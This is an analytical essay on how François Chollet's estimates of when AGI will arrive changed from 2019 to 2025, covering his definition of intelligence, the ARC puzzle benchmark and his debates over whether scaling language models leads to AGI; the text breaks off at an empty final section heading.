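# François Chollet's changing estimate of when AGI will arrive, 2019 to 2025

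## Who Chollet is, what he means by AGI and what ARC tests

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher. He created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks, and ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy but that computers mostly failed for years. He is also a prominent sceptic about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. He long held that ever larger language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would not lead to AGI, which he put about ten years away. In August 2025 he said it was about five years away. The meaning of both estimates depends on his unusual definition of AGI.

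Chollet released Keras in 2015 and spent about ten years at Google. Two Google executives, Jia and Amatriain (2024), announced his departure on 13 November 2024 in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!*. They wrote that Keras had more than two million users and that Waymo's self-driving cars and Spotify's recommendations ran on it. In January 2025 he founded a laboratory, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company wants to combine neural networks with program synthesis, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. He and Knoop had already launched ARC Prize in June 2024, a contest offering over a million dollars in prizes for publicly shared solutions to Chollet's puzzles. He therefore has a professional stake in the view that language models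 on their own fall short, though he held that view well before he had a company.

### Skill and intelligence

His definition comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which begins by criticizing AI researchers for treating a system's victory over people at chess, Go or a video game as a step towards general intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A machine can play well without that ability, because its developers can write the knowledge in by hand or supply unlimited practice data. Chollet says they "buy" skill this way. His example is OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Once the public could play against it, non-champions took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably.

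Skill, on this view, is what a system can do at a given moment, and intelligence is the process that produces skill. If an engineer studies one IQ-test question and writes a program that answers it, the intelligence is the engineer's. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Schematically, each task contributes

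skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, after weighting each by how much one values it.

Chollet defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. All three are measured against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the fraction that the training data supplies, added up step by step and counting only what is relevant and still new to the system. If a slow learner must see the same lesson five times, all five count. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the system's starting state and the shortest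 program that performed perfectly in training. If that training program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score, however high its skill.

In an invented example, two systems start with priors of 0.2 and both reach full skill, 1, at a task of difficulty 0.6. One needed 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The other had to practise the same material repeatedly, which brought its experience to 1.0, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5, although a test of final skill would rate the two equally.

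Nobody can compute the formula for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered it as a guide for research and said it was not meant as the "one true" definition. It covers only efficiency in using information, and leaves out computing power, time and energy, which he listed as other kinds of efficiency one might add. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, one speaker likes the definition but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, and Chollet would probably not object, since he claims that the part he has isolated is the part AI lacked.

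### A puzzle worked by hand

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is Chollet's attempt to test for that part. The 2019 version is now called ARC-AGI-1, since harder successors followed in March 2025 and March 2026. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then an input grid alone. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing output.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very small example, on two-by-two grids. The numbers stand for colours, 0 is the empty background, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

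| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Many rules fit the first demonstration. The rule might be to paint every cell colour 1, or to spread whatever colour is in the top left corner. The second demonstration rules out both, since the colour is now 4 and it starts at the bottom left. "Fill the grid with the one colour present" fits both demonstrations and gives the correct answer, four 8s.

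But "fill the grid with the colour in the left-hand column" fits both pairs too. It also fits the guide's third demonstration, which has a 6 at the bottom left. It fails only on the test, where the 8 is on the right. Most people will never have considered this rule. The test grid has a colour and a position that appear in none of the demonstrations, and choosing the rule that still works there is a small example of generalisation.

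Memorising the demonstrations does not solve the example, because none of them covers a grid with an 8 in it. Memorised rules do not help much either, because the next puzzle has a different rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line until it rebounds off an obstacle. The original set had 1,000 puzzles, most of them made by hand. Of these, 400 were for practice, 400 were in a public evaluation set, and Chollet kept 200 private so that neither the system nor its developers could have seen them. Real puzzles are bigger than the example, up to 30 cells by 30 in ten colours, with 3.3 demonstrations on average. The test-taker has to build the whole output, including its size, and gets three attempts, each of which fails if a single cell is wrong.

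Chollet has admitted that there is a way round this. When he and Knoop launched the prize, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that a developer who generated hundreds of millions of ARC-like puzzles could score very highly simply because they would overlap with the hidden ones. The 2019 paper lists other weaknesses. Chollet had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle demands, he worried that the puzzles might be too similar to one another, and he had no evidence that ARC scores predict performance at anything else. The last weakness matters most for anyone who wants to use ARC scores to measure progress towards AGI. He called his expectations about what a human-level solver would mean "highly speculative".

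AI systems have since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, which has raised a new doubt about what a correct answer shows. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the same puzzles to test whether a system that draws the right grid has learned the rule as a reusable skill, one it can apply in closely related cases.

### What people bring to the test, and how they score

Every test requires some prior knowledge, so Chollet tried to restrict ARC to what he calls core knowledge, an idea from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It covers the assumptions about the world that people are born with or pick up very early: that objects hold together and persist, that some of them pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that space has insides, outsides, distances and directions. ARC excludes language, arrows and pictures of cats. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives fairness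 as the reason. A puzzle in English would favour whoever had read more English, and the score would no longer measure learning well.

ARC may not stay inside that boundary. Patel said he recognised the bouncing patterns in some puzzles from arcade games, and suspected that people who grow up with screens get a kind of training for ARC. Chollet replied that bouncing is part of basic physics and so of core knowledge, most of which, he said, children acquire in their first three or four years. He was more cautious in his 2019 paper, where he acknowledged that the exact content of innate knowledge is unsettled and that ARC may not capture it well.

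The evidence that ARC is "easy for humans" is also weaker than the slogan suggests. For the 2019 paper, Chollet checked only that at least one of three high-IQ people could solve each puzzle. In the interview he said that average people scored about 85%, that any smart person should manage 90 to 95%, and that a five-year-old would get over half. Patel replied that the average came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who may not be typical. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people across all 800 public puzzles. The average score was 76.2% on the practice set and 64.2% on the harder public evaluation set.

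That is well short of 85%, the mark ARC Prize had set for its main award as the lower bound of the human average. For the 2025 version, ARC Prize (2025) instead reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not how many a given person would solve. "Human level" on ARC can mean quite different scores depending on which of these measures is used.

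### Four technical terms

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. After some further tuning, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, even as the model is given new questions. Chollet described the result to Patel as an "interpolative memory", a store of patterns and small programs that the model retrieves and blends.

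Test-time adaptation is any method by which a system changes its state or searches for a solution after it receives a new problem. Jack Cole, a leading ARC competitor, for example, briefly retrained a small language model on each puzzle's demonstrations and artificial variations of them before the model produced an answer. Chollet credited nearly all of the system's performance to this retraining.

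In program synthesis, a computer finds a program that fits a handful of examples. For the puzzle above, the building blocks might include "find the colour that is not background", "take the left-hand column" and "fill the grid". The computer tries combinations, keeps those that reproduce every demonstration, and runs one of them on the test grid. Two or three examples can be enough. The problem is the number of combinations, since ARC programmers typically use 100 to 200 building blocks, and 150 of them can form some 500 million chains of four. Chollet prefers to have a neural network guess which combinations are worth trying, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick a few moves to calculate. He sees Cole's method as related to this approach, with millions of building blocks from pre-training and very shallow recombination.

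A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning), to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. In June 2024, Patel described the idea as something his more optimistic friends expected within a couple of years. Chollet called it an empirical question, but his intuition was that this would be the hard part. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, that September. A reasoning model's weights still do not change while it works. But its chain of steps differs from problem to problem, and a long chain can amount to a search, so people can reasonably disagree about whether this counts as adaptation.

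### What a date for AGI means

In the AI field, a person's "timeline" is their estimate of when AGI will exist, usually a rough middle guess with a wide spread on either side. People tend to give it as a number of years away, which causes some confusion. "Ten years" meant 2029 in 2019 and 2034 in 2024, so someone who repeats the same number every year is moving their predicted date back by a year each time.

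Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires a threshold for what counts as AGI, and the 2019 paper does not really set one. Chollet wrote there that general intelligence is a spectrum, relative to some range of tasks, and that an absolute AGI was "conceptually unsound" as a goal. ARC Prize later set a threshold that could be dated, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, credits the 2019 paper with a definition that has no human comparison and so no such threshold. In that definition, AGI is a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves novel problems for which nobody designed or trained it.

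A popular alternative definition of AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize rejects this as a measure of intelligence because, as Chollet argued in 2019, a system can acquire the skills from enough data. Patel asked him whether it would still be memorisation if a company recorded the screens of all remote workers and trained a model on the recordings, and the model then did all their jobs and produced trillions of dollars of output. "Sure", said Chollet, as long as the work does not change, adding that automation is not the same as intelligence.

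So the two kinds of AGI could arrive years apart, in either order. Software might take over most office work while still needing far more practice than a person to learn anything new. Or a laboratory might build a system that learns as efficiently as a person, then need years to train it for a job such as accountancy. A forecast of 2028 for the automation of most paid work is compatible with a forecast of 2035 for Chollet's AGI, and two people who both say 2030 may be predicting different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

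At least in 2024, Chollet did not expect the gap to be wide in practice. He thought real jobs, especially programming, are full of novelty, and he told Patel that there would be more software engineers in five years.

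## What Chollet said about the distance to AGI from 2019 to early 2024

Before 2024, Chollet talked a great deal about what AI systems lacked but hardly at all about when they would gain it. His statements from that period are the natural place to look for the source of his ten-year estimate.

In 2019 Chollet doubted that AGI was near, that ever larger neural networks would lead to it, and that it would improve itself explosively once built. People tend to group these doubts under the word "sceptic", but none requires the others. For example, someone who expects AGI in three years from a new method may still think that scaling is a dead end. Only the first doubt is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and Chollet said least about that one.

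### Why he did not expect an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical chain reaction. If people build an AI that is good at solving problems in general, it could work on building a better AI, which could do the same, and so on.

Chollet was arguing against the idea of a singularity by 2012, when he wrote *The Singularity Is Not Coming*. According to his website, the essay argued that scientific progress had stayed linear although spending on science grew exponentially. On 27 November 2017 he published the longer essay that made him known for this view. His website calls it *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, but it also circulated with "Impossibility" in the title, which is a stronger claim. Crivello's post about it, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes the essay's summary, in which Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation, people's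 surroundings limit them more than their brains do, and most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied nine days later. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes a tweet in which Chollet advised people not to be "overly attached" to their views, since some of those views are probably wrong.

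He set out the argument at more length in a September 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argued, in part, that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so improving one part soon runs into the limits of another. He said Einstein needed the right problem at the right time, and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

The rest of Chollet's argument is about science, which he regards as the closest thing we have to a superhuman system that improves itself. Science produces computers and the internet, which speed up science. The number of scientists and the computing power available to them have grown exponentially, but on his reading their output has grown only linearly. His evidence was a study by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. The graph was flat in physics, biology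 and medicine, whereas exploding progress should have made important discoveries more frequent. Chollet's explanation is that the first people in a field make the easy discoveries, and their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to keep up with and more expensive experiments to run.

Chollet called this an intuition, not a proof, and another of his suggestions weakens it. He thought progress might stay linear because scientists expect it to. When investment drops, easy discoveries go unclaimed until somebody makes them. If that is right, the linear trend partly reflects how much effort people choose to put in, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the supply of researchers suddenly multiplied, as believers in an intelligence explosion expect from AI systems that can be copied. Chollet accepted that a self-improving system can speed up, and that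 ability in a single narrow field might even explode, but he denied that the whole system would.

All of this concerns what happens after AGI arrives, so it doesn't bear directly on the date. But it removes one common reason for expecting AGI early, the hope that AI will soon do much of the research needed to build it.

### How far away he thought it was

In July 2017, in an essay on the limitations of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), Chollet wrote that researchers were "still very far" from human-level AI. He said their models could cope only with situations close to their past data, while people adapt quickly to radically new ones. In the introduction to his 2019 paper, he again criticized AI systems as brittle, data-hungry and unable to take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers. He did not estimate there how long these problems would take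 to fix.

Two months before that paper appeared, Fridman asked Chollet for a timeline. Chollet answered that deep learning had often surprised him around 2013 and 2014, before anyone had worked out what it could and could not do, but that he had never thought it limitless. He did not think human-level intelligence was very close and gave no date, but he said he saw "no reason why we won't achieve it at some point".

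Chollet came closest to giving a date when he commented on other people's dates on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman asked whether an "AI winter" was coming, a collapse in funding after too many broken promises. Chollet didn't think so, because deep learning was already creating real value, but he complained about founders who told investors that AGI was fifteen or even ten years away. He said this wasn't true and compared such promises to running up credit card debt, with trust in place of money. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which start-ups around 2015 had convinced people would be able to drive anywhere by 2016, 2017 or 2018. In 2019, people were still waiting. He predicted that investors who believed the promises about AGI would wait "maybe 10, 15 years and nothing will happen".

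Taken literally, the remark rules out AGI before 2029 and probably before 2034. Chollet's five-year estimate of August 2025, which points to about 2030, would fall within that period. But the remark is weak evidence. He was scolding fundraisers in conversation, and "none of this" covered several claims, including that deep learning works just like the brain. He may also have meant that nobody had grounds for such dates, not that they would prove wrong.

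Even read literally, the remark only sets a minimum. Someone who rejects an estimate of ten to fifteen years may think AGI is twenty years away, or a hundred. The claim that Chollet came down from "decades" to five years therefore needs another source for the "decades".

Chollet had reasons to avoid saying how far away AGI was. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so machines are not moving along a single line toward "human level". When Fridman raised AGI again later in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Chollet objected that intelligence can never be truly general, and said he was never sure whether people who talk about AGI mean a very clever machine or a human-like one. When the conversation turned to threats from AI, he said he would rather not make long-term predictions.

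In August 2020, in his second appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet described a scale for the distance to AGI, based on how far a system can generalise beyond what it was prepared for. The lowest level is robustness, the aim of ordinary machine learning, which means coping with new examples of a familiar kind. The next is flexibility, which means dealing with surprises within one field that the designers never foresaw. A robot with this ability could make coffee in a kitchen it had never seen. The highest is extreme generalisation. A cooking robot would have it if, say, its owner could leave it to teach itself gardening in a couple of weeks. To reach the human level, a system would have to generalise like this across the same range of activities as a person, with about the same amount of practice.

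He was doubtful about even the middle of this scale. When asked about Tesla's attempt to make cars drive mainly by learning from data, he thought the cars could probably drive themselves under limited conditions but probably not everywhere.

### Why bigger networks would not be enough

Chollet's case against scaling is mostly about data. He said in 2019 that a neural network learns a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, one training example after another. It can fill in the gaps between examples but does badly far away from them, so it needs examples packed densely across the full range of inputs it will face. In his example of sorting a list, a network has to learn from many lists what their sorted versions look like, whereas a short program containing the rule can sort any list. In 2020 he cited a Google study in which some 30 million road situations were not enough to train a driving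 model; a person needs 20 or 30 hours of lessons to learn to drive.

Chollet conceded that there is no hard limit to what a deep network can learn if the examples are dense enough. The dispute about scaling is therefore largely about whether anyone can collect enough data and whether the future will resemble it. He thought the future would differ from the data, and said that a language model trained on text from 2002 would lack common-sense facts and even vocabulary that people used in 2020.

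Chollet expected progress to come from combining neural networks with program synthesis, but he did not think program synthesis was ready. In 2019 he compared it to deep learning in the 1990s, when some solutions existed but researchers were only beginning to understand the basics. The one practical use he knew of was a spreadsheet feature that learns from a few examples how to reformat data such as dates. Deep learning took off in the early 2010s, so extending the comparison further than he did would put the breakthrough in program synthesis in the 2030s.

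In 2019 Fridman put the opposing view to Chollet, citing Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that, over seventy years, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods into which researchers built their own knowledge. Chollet agreed that this had been true in the past, and criticised the thousands of papers whose real contribution was to hard-code knowledge about one task. But he suspected that the lesson would not hold in the same way in future, because data was replacing computing power as the bottleneck and researchers would have to learn to do more with less data.

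By Chollet's second interview, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which provided a test of the opposing view. He was interested in the claim that it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If true, that would have come close to what he means by intelligence. He was not convinced, because he thought GPT-3 had seen so much text that it was probably recognising a task from its training data rather than working out a new one.

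He predicted that larger successors to GPT-3 would write ever more plausible text, but that adding layers and training text would not fix their flaws, because a model optimized only for plausibility is not constrained to be truthful or consistent. GPT-3 could give contradictory answers to the same question asked in two ways. Fridman asked whether a model with 100 trillion parameters, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, would be different in kind. Chollet said no, because OpenAI had already used a crawl of nearly the whole web and nobody could find a hundred times more text.

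Better data might help, as Chollet had seen at Google, where he worked on a model trained on about 350 million images with unreliable labels. Adding more of these images soon brought little improvement, while a smaller, hand-labelled set produced a better model in less time.

The prediction applied only to models scaled up with more layers and more text, not to models trained in another way or allowed to search for an answer. Chollet himself suggested an alternative to scaling alone, in which programmers would write explicit reasoning programs that drew on the knowledge a language model had absorbed. He also thought a giant associative memory might be a large part of intelligence, though not all of it. In an October 2023 essay, he described prompting (wording requests to a language model) as a search through a space of programs. This view credits the model with more than plain pattern-matching,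 but the person writing the prompt directs the search.

### The 2020 contest on ARC

Chollet had evidence from his own test by then. In 2020 Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosted a contest on ARC. Scores began at zero, but within two weeks somebody had solved a few of the hidden puzzles, and by the August interview the best entry had solved about 20%. Chollet called the starting score "a big red flashing light", a sign that the field was missing something. He was also pleased that scores had risen, since a test on which nobody can make progress is no use to researchers. He had held the contest mainly to see whether an entrant would find a trick that beat the benchmark, and nobody had.

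Both conclusions need qualifying. In the same Lex Fridman Podcast conversation, he said that the leading entrants were exploiting flaws in ARC by guessing in advance what kinds of puzzle the hidden set might contain. By his own definition of intelligence, some of that 20% reflected the entrants' intelligence rather than their programs'. The gap between people and machines may therefore have been wider than the score implied, and the guessing was an early, small-scale case of the workaround he later described to Patel. His figure for human performance, "closer to 100%", was also generous, since LeGris and Vong later measured much lower averages.

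The contest also didn't test whether scaling would help. The score of zero that impressed Chollet was the starting point for machines in general. He gave no ARC score for GPT-3 in the interview, and he based his criticism of it on its training data and contradictory answers. A low score in one contest is consistent with his view that larger networks would not help, but it does little to support that view.

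Chollet told Fridman it would "take a while" before machines matched people on ARC, again without giving a number of years. By the time they did, he expected AI systems to be close to human level in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems one has not prepared for, although people might not recognise them as AGI. This is his easiest claim in these interviews to check, because it ties a level of intelligence to a score on a particular test. If a system reached the human score on the original puzzles, Chollet would have to accept that AI was close to human level in fluid intelligence, or explain why the score did not mean what he had expected.

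## The June 2024 case against language models, and what would have changed his mind

In the four years after the Kaggle contest, the best score on ARC's hidden puzzles rose only from about 20% to about 35%. Over the same period, language models went from contradicting themselves to passing the bar exam. Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize on 11 June 2024. The same day, Patel released the interview in which Chollet explained how language models could improve so much while progress on ARC stayed slow.

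Chollet argued that language models store templates for solving problems and fetch them when a familiar problem comes up. Making the models bigger adds templates, and therefore skill, but no intelligence. A model, he said, is one enormous curve fitted to its training data, so it can generalise only to cases near that data. Adapting to something new takes a search for a new program, so he concluded that scaling alone would not produce AGI. Patel played devil's advocate, partly on behalf of friends who expected AGI within a couple of years, and objected to almost every step.

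### Fetching a solution or inventing one

Chollet said that people use the word "reasoning" for two things. Sometimes the solver recognises the type of problem, recalls a matching template, puts in the new values and runs it. At other times there is no template, and the solver has to build a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones. He thought language models did only the first, and that the second was much harder.

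Patel's counterexample was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the best models scored about 95%. One describes a class of 30 students, a fifth of them aged 12, a third aged 13 and a tenth aged 11, and asks how many are some other age. To solve it, a model has to work out three fractions and subtract the results from the total (30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11). Chollet called GSM8K "a memorization benchmark" because a finite stock of solution patterns is enough to solve it. Patel later mentioned that the company Scale had written new questions in the same style. Some models did much worse on them, but Claude and GPT did as well as on the originals. That rules out the possibility that those two had only memorised particular questions and answers, but it doesn't refute Chollet, since a model that had stored the right template would also cope with new numbers.

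His better example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said language models could do this for shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed on nine. Someone who understands the method can use any shift with equal ease. The example therefore separates a problem's familiarity from its difficulty, although he gave Patel no error rates.

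ARC does the same thing on a larger scale. Chollet pointed out that the rule behind any ARC puzzle can be written as a very simple computer program, so complexity can't be why the models fail. Patel suggested that the format might be the reason. A language model received each grid as a string of digits, which would baffle a person too, and models trained on images might do better. Chollet reasonably replied that a language model trained further on some of the puzzles can solve small variations of them, so it can read the grids and represent the rules, but it can't find a rule it hasn't met. He also said that GPT-3 scored zero when people tried it on the public puzzles in 2020, a figure missing from his case against scaling that year.

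### More skill, or more intelligence

The people most optimistic about scaling relied on "scaling laws", the regular improvement in a model's performance as developers use more computing power to train it. Chollet questioned what the performance tests measured. If they reward stored patterns, a model that stores more of them will score higher, and its intelligence need not have increased "one bit". He said GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessor, GPT-3, but the same degree of generalisation.

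Chollet argued that accumulating skills would not add up to general intelligence, because the number of possible tasks is infinite, so even millions of them are a negligible share, and the world keeps producing new ones. He thinks many insects rely on behaviour hard-wired by evolution, and that people evolved intelligence because their surroundings changed too much for that. He compared the problem to a strategy game in which fog covers part of the map. A player could memorise every route if the map were complete and permanent, but has to be able to work out a route when it is patchy and outdated.

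Patel said that people need drilling too and spend years on algebra exercises. Chollet largely agreed, saying that reasoning needs building blocks and that most of what people learn in school is memorisation, but he denied that people are limited to memorisation.

Patel's strongest example came from Google's paper on its Gemini 1.5 model. Google gave the model a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that was not in its training data, and the model could then translate it. Patel said he couldn't have learned to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary, and concluded that training on a larger scale had made the model better at learning.

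Chollet answered that a model that had learned to learn would solve ARC puzzles, since they require far less knowledge than a language does. He also assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. The comparison with ARC is a fair challenge, but the template explanation is much weaker, because he offered no way to tell a reused template from a newly learned skill, and almost any success can be explained this way afterwards. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, which sides with Chollet on most points, expresses uncertainty about who came off best here and calls it very odd that a model could translate Kalamang but not solve ARC.

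Patel also asked why bigger models need fewer examples to learn something. Chollet said that they have more reusable building blocks, and that the trend would continue as long as the new material resembled the old. He defines intelligence as learning from little experience, but his formula also adjusts for priors and generalisation difficulty, so a bigger model can need fewer examples without being more intelligent. It starts with more of the solution in place, so its priors go up as its need for experience goes down, and material that resembles what it has seen has a low generalisation difficulty. His claim that scaling adds no intelligence is therefore a claim about unfamiliar tasks, and he and Patel disagreed about whether any of the gain carries over to those.

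Patel thought the gain did carry over, because he saw intelligence as a spectrum, with some people doing better than others on puzzles like ARC. The models of the day had fewer than a trillion adjustable numbers, against 10 to 30 trillion connections in a human brain, so perhaps they were low on the same spectrum and would move up as they grew. When Patel said that language models were "clearly covering the earliest part of the spectrum", Chollet answered, "I think so". But he denied that more training would move them further along it. He claimed that differences in intelligence between people are mostly genetic and that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein, so what matters is a better architecture. Patel pointed out that brain size also correlates somewhat with intelligence. The Einstein comparison is an argument against relying on more data, but it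 has little bearing on the effect of a larger network.

### What a fitted curve can do

Chollet gave his fullest explanation of the view of language models behind this argument to the physicist Sean Carroll, on the Mindscape podcast later that June. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Training fits a surface to these points. The surface has to be smooth because gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small adjustments by following a slope.

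Points between the training examples also have meaning. A model that can write like a pirate and like Shakespeare can write like a Shakespearean pirate, even if nobody has done so before. Chollet considers this useful, and told Patel that interpolation "can absolutely be creative". But it stays within the region the training examples cover. The *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, Deep Learning with Python, illustrates what happens outside that region with a network trained on a standard set of photographs, which will label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

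Patel objected by citing grokking. When researchers train a small network on a task such as modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock), it may first memorise the training examples and fail on the rest, then start getting the unseen cases right if training continues long enough. Patel took this as proof that a network can move from memorising to a general rule. Chollet said grokking was decades old and had a standard explanation, which is that training keeps simplifying the network's solution, and the simplest solution that fits the examples tends to generalise best. He called this memorisation plus regularisation (a pressure towards simplicity). Patel asked, "A.k.a. generalization?" and Chollet agreed that it leads to generalisation.

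Patel then argued that one program that performs many skills takes up less room than many separate programs, so the pressure to compress should push a large model toward ever more general programs until it reaches fluid intelligence. Chollet agreed that models have to compress what they learn, that they do so by building new programs out of old ones, and that this gives them some generalisation. But he did not accept that this would lead to fluid intelligence. He said the process was "intrinsically limited" because the model is still a curve.

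He asserted that limit without demonstrating it. Grokking is weak evidence against him, because a network that has practised one task for a very long time has learned one rule, and intelligence in his sense would mean finding the next rule from two or three examples. Still, nothing he told Patel rules out a model that learns to do that. No training set can include every task, because the world keeps changing, but a model trained on enormous numbers of tasks could pick up a general method for dealing with new ones.

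Chollet repeatedly cited ARC as evidence that this had not happened. He used it against the Kalamang example, and again when Patel suggested that the middle layers of a language model might already be searching through programs and combining them. "Possibly. Why not?" he said, but then the models should be able to do ARC. Relying on ARC made his position easier to test than most sceptics' positions, and it meant that a good score from a language model would weaken several of his replies at once.

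### Search, and how hard it would be to add

Psychologists sometimes divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Chollet thought that deep learning provided all the tools for System 1 and that the field had almost nothing for System 2. The machine he described to Patel would fill that gap with his preferred method, a program search guided by a neural network. A second network would determine whether to continue with a half-built program or go back. The machine would build each program from a bank of modules, some of them neural networks and some ordinary algorithms.

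He gave Carroll an example of what search can do that interpolation can't. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate designs, keeps the best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. Engineers used one to design an antenna that he said a language model trained on every existing antenna design could not have produced.

Patel's optimistic friends accepted that scaling was not enough and that something like System 2 was missing. They thought developers could add it fairly easily on top of what a scaled-up model had already learned, for example by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer. So both sides accepted the conclusion of Chollet's five-step argument. Their dates differed because they disagreed about how hard the missing part would be to build, which the argument doesn't cover. Chollet's intuition was that it was "the very hard and unobvious part", whereas scaling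 the memory was easy because it took only more data.

Jack Cole's system was the best evidence in the interview on this question, and it supported both sides. Chollet said it would have scored 1 or 2% without its brief retraining on each puzzle, and it scored about 35% with that and some other tricks. He took this to show how much adaptation matters. But Cole's language model had only 240 million parameters, around a thousandth of the size of the leading models by Patel's estimate, and a simple form of adaptation had greatly raised its score. Patel's friends could reasonably have cited this in support of their view.

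### The brittleness of language models

*It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (Chollet, 2024), his keynote at the AGI-24 conference that August, supported the case with evidence that doesn't depend on ARC. He had put together much of it for a 2023 workshop talk, *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (slides, Chollet, 2023).

His simplest example was a trick question. Asked whether ten kilos of steel are heavier than one kilo of feathers, the early ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. The web is full of the version with one kilo of each, and the model answered that version instead. Altered versions of other well-known puzzles caused the same mistake. Changing the names in a passage, or the numbers in a formula, could also turn a right answer into a wrong one. According to the 2023 slides, GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, although it must have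 seen many examples. Even Chollet was surprised when researchers found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" could not infer that B is A.

He explained these failures with a single hypothesis, that a language model's performance depends entirely on how familiar a task is and not at all on how complex it is. Companies fix individual failures by hiring people to write or correct answers to the questions their models get wrong, and he estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people did this work full time. According to the 2023 slides, a model that gets a question wrong will therefore answer it correctly after a week or two, but fail again if someone changes the names in it.

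This is good evidence that models had learned many things in a shallow way, but Chollet drew stronger conclusions from it than it supports. He said that any question a model answers correctly can be reworded, in a way still clear to a person, so that the model fails. No test could refute that, since there might always be a wording nobody has tried that causes failure. How often ordinary rewording causes failure, and whether that rate is falling, is more relevant to the distance to AGI. He also said that developers had made basically no progress on these limitations since they began using large models of this type more than five years earlier. But in the same talk he reported that most leading models scored between 5 and 9% on a partly hidden set of ARC puzzles and that the newest, Claude 3.5, scored 21%.

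He found those scores "intriguing" because they were not zero. If they came from a small core of reasoning, developers could scale it up and eventually reach AGI. If they came from memorised patterns, developers would be correcting failures one at a time forever. He had asked which explanation was right in the 2023 slides, when the range was 5 to 10%, and in August 2024 he still treated the question as open, a more cautious position than the one he took with Patel.

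Chollet also placed language models on a five-rung ladder of abstraction, which the 2023 slides illustrate with addition. The first rung is a list of isolated facts, such as that two plus two is four. The second is organised knowledge, such as a table for adding numbers to two that is mostly right but contains a mistake. The third is a method of addition that works for any numbers. The fourth is the ability to produce new methods for new problems, and the fifth, AGI, is the ability to do so from very few examples. In the keynote he put language models between the second and third rungs. He said that fixing all their known faults would get them to the third, and that reaching the fourth would take a "massive jump".

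### The off-ramp and the lost years

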